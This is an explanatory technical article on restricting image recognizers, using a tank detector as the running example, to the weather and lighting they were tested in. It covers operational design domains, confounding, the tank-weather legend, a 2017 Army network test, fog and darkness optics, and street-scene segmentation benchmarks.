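# Restricting a tank-recognition system to the weather and light in which it was tested

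## What it means to validate a tank recognizer for daylight and clear weather

An image recognizer is a program that detects whether a picture contains a given kind of object, such as a tank. To train one, programmers collect photographs, label each "tank" or "no tank", and run an optimization procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match as many labels as possible. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the program will perform on a new picture, so the main evidence that it works is its score on labeled pictures. That score holds for conditions like those in the pictures, so a recognizer tested only on clear days has no measured accuracy at night or in rain, fog or snow. Engineers usually record the conditions that the tests covered and restrict the recognizer to them.

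In an invented example, a team photographs tanks, and the same countryside without tanks, on a few clear days. It trains a recognizer on most of the photographs and holds back 1,000 for testing, half of which show a tank. The recognizer classifies 950 of the 1,000 correctly, an accuracy of 95%. It misses the tank in 30 of the 500 photographs that show one, a miss rate of 6%, and reports a tank in 20 of the 500 that don't, a false-alarm rate of 4%. If the recognizer scans 10,000 pictures of which only 100 contain a tank, then at the same rates it finds 94 of the tanks and raises 396 false alarms. About four in five of its alarms are wrong, although its overall accuracy is still about 96%.

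The team holds photographs back because a program can fit its training pictures closely, or even memorize them, and still do badly on new ones. How well this works depends on which photographs the team holds back.

### Held-out pictures from the same days

The simplest way to choose test photographs is to draw them at random from the whole collection. Each test photograph then closely resembles some in the training set, with the same sun, the same haze and sometimes the same tank a second later. Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, calls one farm on one day a session. A random split puts pictures from the same session in both the training and test sets, so it tests a program only under the conditions of its training data. Kang trained a program to name crop diseases from photographs. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that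 counts both misses and false alarms and gives every disease equal weight, was 0.823 on a random split and 0.762 when the test pictures came from dates absent from the training set. The score fell to 0.323 when whole farms were held out, but that figure exaggerates the effect of a new place, since only 35% of those test pictures showed a combination of crop, plant part and disease that occurred in training.

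Wildlife cameras are a starker example. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites work by Schneider and colleagues on 47,279 Canadian park photographs, in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, and models learn to rely on it.

Training on images from the morning and testing on images from the afternoon doesn't help much either. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three ways of splitting the data for a program that separates the colour of surfaces from the light falling on them. The program's quality score was 17.65 decibels on a random split, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 on new scenes. Lighting and materials persist through a scene, so a split by time leaves most of the inflation in the score.

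The tank team's 950 right answers are therefore evidence about the few days on which it went out. They are weak evidence about other clear days and no evidence about night. To support even the modest claim "95% in clear daylight", the team has to test on new clear days. Suppose it does and gets 95% again (this figure is also invented).

### Accuracy depends on the mix of conditions

A single accuracy figure is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each one occurs:

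A = Σ p(c) × a(c), summed over all conditions c

Here p(c) is the share of pictures that come from condition c, and a(c) is the recognizer's accuracy in that condition. The shares add up to 1. On the team's test set p(day) is 1, so A is the daytime accuracy, 95%. If the same recognizer is used where half the pictures are taken at night, and its accuracy at night is 40% (an invented figure), then A = 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%.

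*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example with pets. A program recognizes cats correctly 95% of the time and dogs 85%. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, and either could have reached 90.7% by re-weighting the results, because each had pictures of both animals. Re-weighting requires test data for every class of situation that occurs in use with more than negligible probability.

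The tank team has no night pictures to re-weight. The 40% used above for a(night) was only an illustration, and the real value is unknown. With half the use at night, A could be anything from 47.5%, if the recognizer is wrong about every night picture, to 97.5%, if it is right about every one. Engineers can often estimate how a bridge or an engine will perform in untested conditions, because known physics connects one test point to the next. The tank team has no such basis for guessing that the recognizer is "a bit worse than by day". According to the US Department of Defense, comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible only when testers can describe its performance envelope, which lets them interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them, and machine-learning systems lack the underlying theory for that.

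An average can also hide poor accuracy in a condition that someone has measured. If only one picture in twenty is taken at night, the same invented accuracies give an average of 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 40% = 92.25%, which looks tolerable even though the recognizer gets three in five night pictures wrong. Wiesbrock describes a hypothetical system for spotting people on railway tracks that misses dark-skinned people far more often than light-skinned people and still roughly meets its average target. The remedy is to require the target error rate in each group separately.

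Validating a recognizer for a condition, then, means testing it on enough independent pictures from that condition to support a stated error rate. For small error rates, Wiesbrock gives the number of pictures as n ≥ (z/d)² × p̂, where p̂ is the measured error rate, d is the margin the testers will accept on either side of it, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. An error rate of 5% with a margin of one percentage point needs about 1,900 pictures. At that error rate, the tank team's 1,000 pictures give a margin of about 1.4 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many pictures. The formula assumes random, independent draws, so ten frames of one parked tank provide little more information than one.

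### Distribution shift and confounding

Distribution shift is a difference between the pictures on which developers trained and tested a system and the pictures it meets in use. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying such shifts, distinguishes a change in the mix of groups already in the training data from the arrival of a new source, such as a hospital or wildlife camera absent from that data. A changed mix alters p(c), and testers who know each a(c) can re-weight them for the new mix. A new source adds a condition for which no a(c) exists. Night is a new source for the tank recognizer, much as unexpected weather can be for a self-driving car, an example from *BREEDS* (2020).

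Confounding is an accidental link in the data that a recognizer can learn in place of the object. If the team had photographed tanks on two days and empty countryside on two others, any difference between the days, such as haze or wet grass, could have predicted the label as well as the tank did. The often-repeated story of a network that learned the weather instead of the tanks is about confounding. Kang found that the date and time of a photograph were enough to match the model from a published crop disease study. On the study's test set, a classifier given only the date and time scored 0.9095, while the study's model, which used both the photograph and greenhouse sensors, had scored 0.9037. Half of the test pictures were also among the training and validation pictures, which probably inflates both scores.

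Statisticians use "confounder" more strictly, to mean a common cause of two things. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends "shortcut" for the looser sense common in machine learning.

Shift and confounding can occur separately. A confounded recognizer keeps its score as long as the accidental link holds, and *Feature salience* (2026) attributes the harm to links that are unstable between training and use. A recognizer that has learned the outline of hull and turret, with no confounding, can still fail at night because the outline may not be visible in a dark picture. Photographing tanks and empty fields on the same days is a worthwhile way to reduce confounding, but it doesn't measure the recognizer's accuracy at night.

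### Conditions designed for, tested and met in use

A recognizer's operational domain is the stated set of conditions in which people may use it, covering light, weather, ground, range, viewing angle and sensor. As an invented example, the tank recognizer's domain might be daylight without rain, snow or fog, on open grassland, at a range of 200 to 1,000 metres, viewed from ground level with the same camera as in the tests.

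According to NIST, the US standards institute, the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership originally proposed the term "operational design domain" for automated vehicles. ASAM, which writes standards for automotive testing, gives the example of a motorway chauffeur system whose domain is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions. Other fields have since adopted the term. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that the European Union's aviation safety agency extends it to any AI-based system. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) applies it to a vision system that looks for drones, with details as fine as the sun's position.

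Terminology varies. ASAM, for example, reserves "operational domain" for real-world conditions. Whatever terms they use, people often confuse the conditions that the makers designed a system for, the conditions they tested it in, and the conditions it meets in use.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an illustrative aircraft take-off function for which the specified conditions, the conditions the model is designed for, and the conditions met in operation all differ. The specification covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, at speeds up to Mach 0.4. Take-off data from below sea level are too scarce, so the designers restrict the learned model to sea level and higher. In operation, heavy cargo aircraft may exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, perhaps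 reaching Mach 0.5. Similarly, a buyer may ask for a tank recognizer that works day and night, but if the team tests it only on clear days, the unit that receives it will have no measured error rate when it drives into fog at dusk.

Automated driving has a standard term for part of this gap, "target operational domain", which means the conditions in which people expect a system to operate. *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), an entry in the EU-funded CCAM taxonomy, takes the term from the standard ISO 34503 and adds that these conditions may lie outside the design domain.

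A written domain can also be too coarse. "Clear daylight" includes low winter sun and snow on the ground, but the team's few days may have had neither. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the design domain as a fairly high-level description in words, while the network receives pixels. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins gives the example of vehicle cameras that work poorly when bright sunlight strikes at an oblique angle, and advises including such lighting details in the domain. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that fit the written description but would have fallen outside it if it had listed one more parameter. An image of a tank in snow on a cloudless day could be an example.

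### Restricting use until the next test

When a recognizer is used outside its tested conditions, the people responsible can restrict it to those conditions, or collect pictures from the untested ones and test again. Hawkins's guidance for road vehicles relies on restriction. If developers cannot show that a vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, they may need to narrow them further. A vehicle that leaves its defined conditions has to detect this and reach a safe state, for example by handing control to the driver. The equivalent for a tank recognizer is to hand the decision to a person at dusk. This requires a way to detect dusk, such as a soldier with a watch or a runtime monitor (a separate check that runs during use).

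Collecting pictures and testing the recognizer takes longer. The team needs pictures with and without tanks from each of many nights, some moonlit and some not. To measure the night error rate to within one percentage point, it needs about 1,900 independent test pictures if that rate is 5%, and more if it is higher. It will probably also have to retrain the recognizer and then repeat the daytime test, because the 95% was measured before retraining. Until the team has done all this, anyone who orders the recognizer used at night is guessing how accurate it will be.

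Nobody can compare the recognizer with the alternatives at night until its accuracy there is measured. It might turn out to be 90% accurate, and even a mediocre recognizer may be better than none. Its confidence scores can't replace the measurement, because the team could have checked their calibration (how well they match how often the recognizer is right) only by day. The restriction is also less limiting than it first seems, because it only stops people from acting on the night output. The team can still point the camera at a field after dark, record the output and compare it with what was there.

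## Tank photographs: an old story and an Army test

The best-known case of a tank recognizer failing because of the weather probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network (a program of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections) to find camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers take 100 photographs of woods with tanks and 100 of woods without, train the network on half of each, and test it on the rest. It classifies every test photograph correctly. The Pentagon then tests the network on its own photographs, where it does no better than chance. Somebody later notices that the researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather.

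People have told this story for more than thirty years, sometimes to explain why they distrust the technology. Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* repeats it but warns that it may be apocryphal. The article describes how US defense agencies lost interest in neural networks after the enthusiasm of the 1990s. By then, an Air Force physicist who still worked on neural networks avoided the term when discussing funding.

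### The search for a source

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern Branwen looked for the story's origin and collected versions that disagree about nearly everything. The earliest full version in print, a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, puts the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, told it the other way round in 2008. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that one roll of film had been developed darker than the other. In Blay Whitby's 2012 textbook, the difference is the angle of the shadows, because the photographer took the pictures with tanks in the morning and the ones without tanks after lunch. In other versions the tanks are American and Russian, or real and plywood, and one man remembers hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network.

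None of them cites an original report. Jeff Kaufman, who had searched earlier, noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that the Dreyfus article calls the story a "legend", while Hubert Dreyfus's book, published the same year as the article, tells it in almost the same words without that qualification. Anyone who read only the book would have taken the story as fact. Kaufman also thought it odd that nobody had ever said they had worked on the project.

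The nearest thing to a first-hand account is an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent to Yudkowsky in 2013. Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where a speaker described training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. In a question from the audience, Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy one. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He didn't claim that anyone had checked this, and Branwen thinks Fredkin would probably have heard if someone had proved him right.

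Branwen suggests that the work Fredkin heard about may have been a Philco-Ford project, which Kanal and Randall (1964) described in *Recognition system design by statistical analysis*. The project used layers of threshold units to look for tanks in aerial photographs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and outputs a 1 if the total passes a set level. Units in the first layer each covered a small patch of the picture, and later layers combined their outputs. According to Branwen, the paper reports no failure, nor any later trial that could have exposed one. The photographs seem to have been taken from below the clouds and in similar light.

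The processing also makes the failure in the story unlikely. Before classifying a picture, the program ran it through a filter called the Laplacian, which replaces the brightness at each point with the difference between that point and its surroundings. Brightening every point by the same amount doesn't change those differences, so a network that receives only the differences has little chance of learning that tank pictures are brighter overall.

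In a 1991 foreword that Branwen quotes, Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army agency sponsoring it to classify the final reports. The promised funding then went to a group working on optical methods. That could explain why no published paper addressed the rumor, although Kanal was describing his own results and may not have been neutral.

The link between Fredkin's question and this project is still a guess. Fredkin remembered a net that someone had trained, whereas Kanal wrote that his group calculated its weights by statistical methods instead of iterative training. Other groups were also working on tanks, and Fredkin may have heard a talk by one of them. Branwen doubts that the story came from another project, because declassified reports of it should have surfaced by now. However, at least one report of a similar project has surfaced. *Analysis of Prenormalization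 Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), which the CIA released in 2005, describes a learning program that its developers tested on images of tanks, aircraft, bridges and road intersections. They mainly wanted to keep the error rate steady when a target turned or shifted within the frame. Nobody has produced evidence of an Army network that learned the weather.

The Philco-Ford group was also more careful about testing than the researchers in the story. In a 1968 paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Harley, Kanal and Randall insisted on testing with pictures independent of those used for design, and calculated how many they would need. To show with 95% confidence that a recognizer finds at least 95% of tanks, it has to find 59 in a row. A recognizer that finds exactly 95% would do that only about 4.9% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). If it misses one, the test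 needs 93 tanks in total.

False alarms were a harder problem. The group wanted at most one in every 100 photographs. They assumed that each photograph had a million points and that every point would be searched for 100 kinds of target in 60 orientations, which gives six billion opportunities for a false alarm per photograph. They also limited the 95% figure to targets that were unobscured and not camouflaged, which is an operational domain with only two conditions.

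### Whether a modern network could make the same mistake

Branwen accepts that biased collections of pictures cause real errors but thinks the story exaggerates the danger. Programmers now commonly rescale the brightness of each picture before training and add brighter, darker, cropped or tinted copies, so that overall brightness predicts very little. Convolutional networks, a common type for images, pass small filters across the picture and so tend to detect edges and shapes. Programmers often train them on a million or more varied photographs before training them on the specialized collection.

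A developer can also check what the network has learned by mapping which parts of a picture most affect its output. In a test that Branwen cites, Henderson and Rothe covered parts of a tank photograph. Hiding the tank's treads affected a standard network's output, but hiding the sky had little effect.

To gauge how much bias matters in practice, Branwen cites Torralba and Efros, who in 2011 trained recognizers on one collection of photographs and tested them on others. A car recognizer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs from the web, scored 57% on ImageNet and 36% on another collection. Performance did not fall close to zero in any of their comparisons, which Branwen takes as a sign that the recognizers had learned something general about cars.

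This is a good case against the literal story. A modern network is unlikely to learn only average brightness and then reach the field without anybody noticing. The case is less reassuring for someone who relies on a stated error rate. The car recognizer lost more than a third of its accuracy, and a user who had planned on 57% would have been badly misled. Branwen asks why, if the problem is so serious, people can't point to many deployed systems that bias has made entirely useless, but a tank recognizer can do a lot of harm without being entirely useless. He also expects the problem to limit itself, since errors become new training examples. That depends on someone finding the errors, and nobody will find a missed tank in a picture that no person looks at.

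Branwen would rather people used real examples, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has a good one. His project photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The resulting recognizer was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the influential image regions showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich, who already knew the tank story, was embarrassed. He advises randomizing the order of the photographs even when you don't know what you are guarding against.

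### Why the story is about confounding

In the tank story, the training photographs include both sunshine and cloud, but none show tanks in sunshine or empty woods under cloud, so the weather is a confounder. Neither this story nor the insect example shows what happens when a daylight recognizer is used at night.

Suppose a program outputs "tank" whenever the sky is cloudy and "no tank" whenever it is sunny. In the researchers' 200 photographs, the sky is cloudy in every picture with a tank and sunny in every picture without one, so the program scores 100%, including on the held-out half. If half of the Pentagon's photographs show a tank, and clouds are equally common with and without one, the program scores 50%. If the Pentagon had photographed tanks only in sunshine and empty woods only under cloud, the program would have scored zero. The score can fall this way even if the new photographs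 contain no kind of weather, ground or vehicle that the old ones lacked.

The researchers could have prevented this by photographing scenes with and without tanks in both sunshine and cloud, with the same proportion of tanks in each. They could then have tested the network fairly in both kinds of weather and would not have needed to restrict it to either.

The invented team already photographed its tanks and empty countryside in the same weather, but its system would still face a shift from day to night, because rearranging daytime pictures can't produce night ones.

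If a recognizer relies on a confound such as the weather, its score is misleading even in the conditions tested. The network in the story would have raised a false alarm over every empty wood on a cloudy day, although it had scored 100% on a collection with many cloudy pictures. A team therefore has to make sure that the test was sound in the conditions it covered before restricting a recognizer to them.

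### The Army Research Laboratory's test of 2017

Army researchers eventually tested a neural network on photographs of tanks in bad weather. Tunick and Meyers (2017), in *Developing Scene Understanding Neural Software for Realistic Autonomous Outdoor Missions*, used a version of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that was already old by then. Tests of newer models on street scenes are a much better guide to how bad weather affects current models, but few published tests use ordinary photographs of tanks.

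The network was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures to tell apart 1,000 categories of object, one of them army tanks. Training took 65 passes through the pictures and about 32 days on a notebook computer. Even without bad weather, the network's first answer was often wrong. It was right for 56.6% of ImageNet's validation pictures, and the right category was among the top five answers for 79.7%.

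For each picture the network produces a score s for every category, and a last step turns the scores into confidences:

confidence in category i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over all 1,000 categories j

The confidences add up to 100%, so a network with no idea at all would give each category 0.1%.

Tunick had seen signs of trouble a year earlier, in a trial described in *Mission Driven Scene Understanding* (2016). The trial used four pictures from the training set, and the network's confidence was much lower for the one with poor light and visibility. The same picture appears to be in the 2017 report, where it shows a tank on a road in dim light, trailing smoke. The network gave the tank category 9.4%, compared with 92.4% for a locomotive that also trailed smoke. If it is the same picture, the network scored this low on an image it had trained on.

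Tunick and Meyers then tested the network on pictures of tanks in a range of conditions. Its confidence in the right category was 1.2% for a tank under dark cloud, and 2.4% and 4.9% for two tanks in snow. It missed a tank in rain and mud altogether and labeled the picture "valley". It did better with a tank half hidden in tall vegetation, at about 40%, and it correctly identified a tank close to the camera with a sandstorm behind it. Results were similar for pictures of lighthouses. Confidence was 8.9% for one with a lightning strike, and the right answer wasn't among the top five for one in dense fog.

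These results are for single pictures, and there are reasons not to rely on them. The 1.2% is still twelve times what each category would get if confidence were split evenly, and ImageNet has separate categories for half-tracks and cannon that can reduce the confidence given to "tank". Tunick and Meyers also found that they had used two copies of one forest picture, resized or cropped slightly differently, and that the network had given the copies different confidences and ranked the categories in a different order.

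In the lighthouse pictures, training seems to have mattered as much as visibility. Tunick and Meyers ran some of the same pictures through a second network of similar design, which other researchers had trained on photographs of places. For the picture with the lightning, its confidence in "lighthouse" was 98%, compared with 8.9% for the first network. The two networks choose from different lists of categories, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but enough of the lighthouse was evidently visible in the storm for a suitably trained network to recognize it.

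The larger part of the test used 114 pictures in six settings. Each setting included six pictures without a tank, so 78 pictures showed one. The report's table lists 43 tanks recognized, which is 55% of those 78. Dividing by all 114 pictures would give a misleading 38%, because it would count pictures that had no tank to recognize.

| Setting | Pictures with a tank | Tanks recognized | Share | 95% interval |
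|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass field | 12 | 11 | 92% | 65–99% |
| Desert | 24 | 16 | 67% | 47–82% |
| Beach | 10 | 6 | 60% | 31–83% |
| City | 10 | 6 | 60% | 31–83% |
| Snow | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6–51% |
| Forest | 12 | 2 | 17% | 5–45% |
| All | 78 | 43 | 55% | 44–66% |

Tunick and Meyers give only counts. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

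Here p is the share recognized, n is the number of pictures, and z is again 1.96. For snow, p is 0.2 and n is 10, which gives 0.28 ± 0.23. The simpler textbook formula would give a range of −5% to 45%, but a recognition rate can't be negative.

The intervals for grass and snow don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Most other comparisons are inconclusive. There were also only ten tanks in snow, far short of the 59 straight successes that Harley, Kanal and Randall had wanted before anyone claimed a 95% detection rate.

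The grass and snow pictures show different tanks in different places, and the report doesn't match them for range or viewing angle, so the gap between the two results can't be attributed to snow. The forest result, as low as the one for snow, may have nothing to do with weather, since trees hide tanks on clear days too. Rain, fog and darkness have no separate rows, so a rainy street would count as "city", along with dry ones. Tunick and Meyers also don't say whether "recognized" means that the tank was the network's first answer or only among the top five.

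The test also gives little indication of how well a recognizer trained only on clear days would do. ImageNet's photographs come from many photographers and weren't limited to good weather, so this network's training images probably included some snow and cloud, though perhaps seldom with a tank. A recognizer trained without any snow or cloud might do worse.

Tunick and Meyers put more weight on a different result. They counted a "scenario", such as a tank in the desert, as detected only if the first network's top answer was the tank and the second network's top answer was the setting. Together, the two networks detected 15 of 78 scenarios (19%), none of them in snow or forest, with no false positives. Only 36 pictures had no tank, so the absence of false positives is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 8%.

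In *Space–Time Environmental Image Information for Scene Understanding* (2016), Tunick had proposed storing the time, position, sun angle, weather, visibility and ground conditions with every image as the camera takes it. With those records, a tester could have sorted the 114 pictures by weather as well as by setting, and seen which combinations were missing.

### What fog, darkness, rain and snow do to a picture

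Too many other factors varied in the Army test for it to isolate the effect of weather. Optics predicts how weather changes the picture, but not how a given recognizer will respond. The discussion below covers visible-light cameras; thermal cameras, which record heat, have different weaknesses.

Fog affects a picture in two ways. Droplets scatter some of the light from the tank out of the line of sight, and they scatter daylight into it, which lays a pale veil over everything. Both effects grow with distance. If a tank and the grass beside it differ in brightness by some amount up close, the difference that survives at distance d is

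C(d) = C(0) × exp(−βd)

where β measures how strongly the air scatters and absorbs light. Visibility, V, is conventionally the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. Setting exp(−βV) to 0.02 gives β = 3.9/V. At 500 metres, then, about 82% of the contrast remains when visibility is 10 kilometres, and 14% when it is 1 kilometre, the usual upper limit for calling something fog.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera records brightness from 0 to 255, and that the tank measures 20 and the grass 50 up close, while the fog itself measures 80. With 1 kilometre of visibility, the tank at 500 metres measures about 72 and the grass about 76, so the difference between them shrinks from 30 levels to 4. Software can stretch those 4 levels back to 30, but it stretches the camera's noise by the same factor. A single adjustment also doesn't suit the whole picture, because a tank at 200 metres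 in the same fog keeps 46% of its contrast and one at 1,000 metres keeps 2%. Brightness rescaling, which makes the mistake in the legend unlikely, therefore only partly corrects for fog.

This also means that "fog" is too vague a word for a written domain. A tank 200 metres away is fairly easy to see in fog with 1 kilometre of visibility. At 500 metres in fog with 200 metres of visibility, less than 0.01% of the contrast remains, and neither a person nor a program could find the tank in an ordinary photograph.

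Darkness leaves the contrast between tank and grass about the same but makes it harder to detect through the noise. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies between exposures by about √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N = √N. Reducing the light to a hundredth therefore reduces the signal-to-noise ratio to a tenth.

If a patch of grass sends 10,000 photons to each pixel and a tank sends 8,000 (again invented figures), the difference of 2,000 is about twenty times the random variation. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 100 and 80, and the difference is only about twice the variation. With a ten-thousandth, they are 1 and 0.8, and the grass and tank can hardly be told apart from a single pixel. Light from a full moon is several hundred thousand times weaker than midday sunlight. Averaging over many pixels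 helps, so a large, near tank stays detectable in weaker light than a small, distant one. But the camera's electronics also add noise, which matters most when the light is weakest.

A camera can compensate for dim light by keeping its shutter open longer, but as Tunick points out, that blurs anything that moves. Lengthening the exposure from a thousandth of a second to a tenth collects a hundred times as much light, but a tank driving at 36 kilometres an hour travels a metre in that tenth of a second. The recognizer then receives a smeared outline, unlike those in the team's sharp daytime photographs.

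Rain scatters light much as thin fog does and adds bright streaks to the image. Drops on an exposed lens distort whatever is behind them. Rain also darkens soil, wet armor can reflect the sky, and mud hides the wheels and tracks that help to distinguish a tank from a truck.

Snow on the ground can impair recognition even on a clear day. An olive tank is close in shade to summer grass but looks dark against snow. This contrast often makes the tank easier for a person to see, but a recognizer trained only on tanks on grass has had no examples of it. A camera that sets its exposure by the bright snow may also reduce the tank to a near-black silhouette. Snow that settles on the tank whitens its upper surfaces and breaks up its outline.

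Shadows change in clear weather too. A tank 2.4 metres high casts a shadow 1.4 metres long when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, and one nearly 14 metres long, about twice the length of the hull, when the sun is at 10 degrees. Under heavy cloud it casts hardly any shadow. If the invented team took all its photographs around noon in June, none of its training pictures would show the long shadows that tanks cast on a clear December afternoon.

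## The same streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Public photographs of tanks are too scarce to show how each kind of weather affects a recognizer. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) used 959 photographs from the web, covering 15 kinds of military vehicle. After some were set aside for training and tuning, 449 remained for testing, or about 30 of each kind. An even split among clear weather, fog, rain, snow and night would leave about six of each kind per condition. Armed forces have more pictures but often restrict access to them.

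The best controlled measurements of how weather and light affect recognition come from road scenes. Streets are much easier than tanks to photograph in any weather, and developers of automated cars need to know how well their cameras work in bad conditions.

### How ACDC pairs its pictures

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes 8,012 photographs taken from a car in Switzerland, mostly in towns. Half show fog, night, rain or snow, with about 1,000 pictures of each, and each of these is paired with a picture of the same place by day in clear weather. To make the pairs, the team drove each route twice, and a program matched the two drives by their GPS positions. Each bad-weather drive had only one of the four conditions, so the fog drives took place by day and without rain or snow. The team kept only the stretches where the condition was intense.

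Unlike the pictures in the Army test of 2017, ACDC's pairs show the same buildings and road layout from roughly the same viewpoint, so the main differences are weather and light. Most of the networks in these tests learned from Cityscapes, a collection of clear daytime street photographs, and a network can lose accuracy just because the camera is different. The clear pictures from ACDC's own camera show how much accuracy a network loses even without bad weather or darkness.

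The two paired drives differ in traffic as well as in weather or light. The camera was also behind the windshield in fog, rain and snow but in front of it for the night and clear drives, so the fog, rain and snow comparisons include the effect of the glass.

Annotators gave each pixel one of 19 labels, such as road, car or person, and took 3.3 hours per picture on average. They first labeled what they could identify from the bad-weather picture alone, then used a clear picture of the same place and the surrounding video to fill in what they had missed. A curb under snow can therefore have a correct label even though nobody could have found it in the snowy picture. A person who saw only the bad-weather pictures would make some of the errors below too.

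### The overlap score

The main task in these tests is semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. For each category, the score compares the region that the network labeled with the true region:

IoU = correctly labeled pixels / (correctly labeled + wrongly included + missed pixels)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". In an invented example, a car covers 1,000 pixels and the network labels 1,000 pixels "car", but only 800 of them are on the car. The network has wrongly included 200 pixels and missed 200, so the IoU is 800/(800 + 200 + 200), or 67%. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all 19 categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. All the segmentation scores below are mIoU percentages unless otherwise noted. They are not miss rates, because a network can find every car and still score lower for drawing the edges badly.

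### What clear-weather networks lost in 2021

DeepLabv2, already an older network when ACDC appeared in 2021, scored 51.7 on ACDC's clear pictures and 38.0 on its bad-weather pictures after training only on Cityscapes. SegFormer, a newer network that Sakaridis and colleagues added in an extended version of their study, scored 68.4 and 56.8. Because the camera and routes were the same, the drops of 13.7 and 11.6 points are the best estimates of the effect of weather and darkness on these networks.

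Part of that loss occurs because the pictures contain less information. Sakaridis and colleagues trained one DeepLabv2 on clear ACDC pictures and another on bad-weather ones. Each scored better on its own kind of picture, the first at 62.5 and the second at 55.3. A gap of 7.2 points therefore remained even with suitable training, so perhaps half of the original 13.7-point loss came from a lack of such training. This estimate is rough because the bad-weather network had twice as many training pictures.

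The losses differed a lot by condition. The next table shows how DeepLabv3+, a widely used successor, performed in each condition after training on clear streets and after training on that condition.

| Training of DeepLabv3+ | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daytime streets only | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| The tested condition only | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Difference | 23.0 | 34.2 | 23.5 | 28.5 |

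Night was the worst condition by a wide margin. Training on other bad weather helped somewhat. Networks trained on fog, rain and snow scored 40.7, 46.0 and 38.0 respectively at night, compared with 25.0 for the network trained on clear weather and 59.2 for the one trained on night pictures.

A DeepLabv2 trained on only 100 real, labeled bad-weather pictures scored 47.1 on the bad-weather test, while one trained on the 2,975 training pictures in Cityscapes scored 38.0. At 3.3 hours per picture, labeling those 100 would take about 330 hours. Adding bad-weather pictures to the training didn't have to harm daytime performance. Another network, HRNet, trained on both collections together and scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, at least about as good as when it was trained on each separately.

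These averages are a poor guide to performance on any one kind of object. After training on night pictures, DeepLabv3+ scored 85.0 for cars and 8.3 for trucks at night.

### Large pretrained networks

Developers now pretrain much larger networks on much larger collections of varied images. They then train the network, or a smaller one attached to it, on labeled street pictures. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, credits this change with significant progress on unfamiliar conditions. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) compares methods from the past eight years, all of which used labeled pictures only from Cityscapes. Its own method, SIFR, combines two pretrained networks. The scores are better compared with each other than with those of 2021, because the test pictures may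 differ.

| Method | Year | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBN | 2018 | 63.8 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 21.2 |
| RobustNet | 2021 | 64.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 | 24.3 |
| HGFormer | 2023 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 52.7 |
| CMFormer | 2024 | 77.8 | 67.6 | 64.3 | 33.7 |
| REIN | 2024 | 79.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 55.9 |
| FADA | 2024 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 57.4 |
| SIFR | 2026 | 83.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 57.9 |

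The 2021 losses are no longer typical. Performance at night has improved by almost 37 points since 2018, more than in any other condition, but it is still the worst, 16 points below rain. Progress at night has also slowed, with a gain of only two points from REIN to SIFR.

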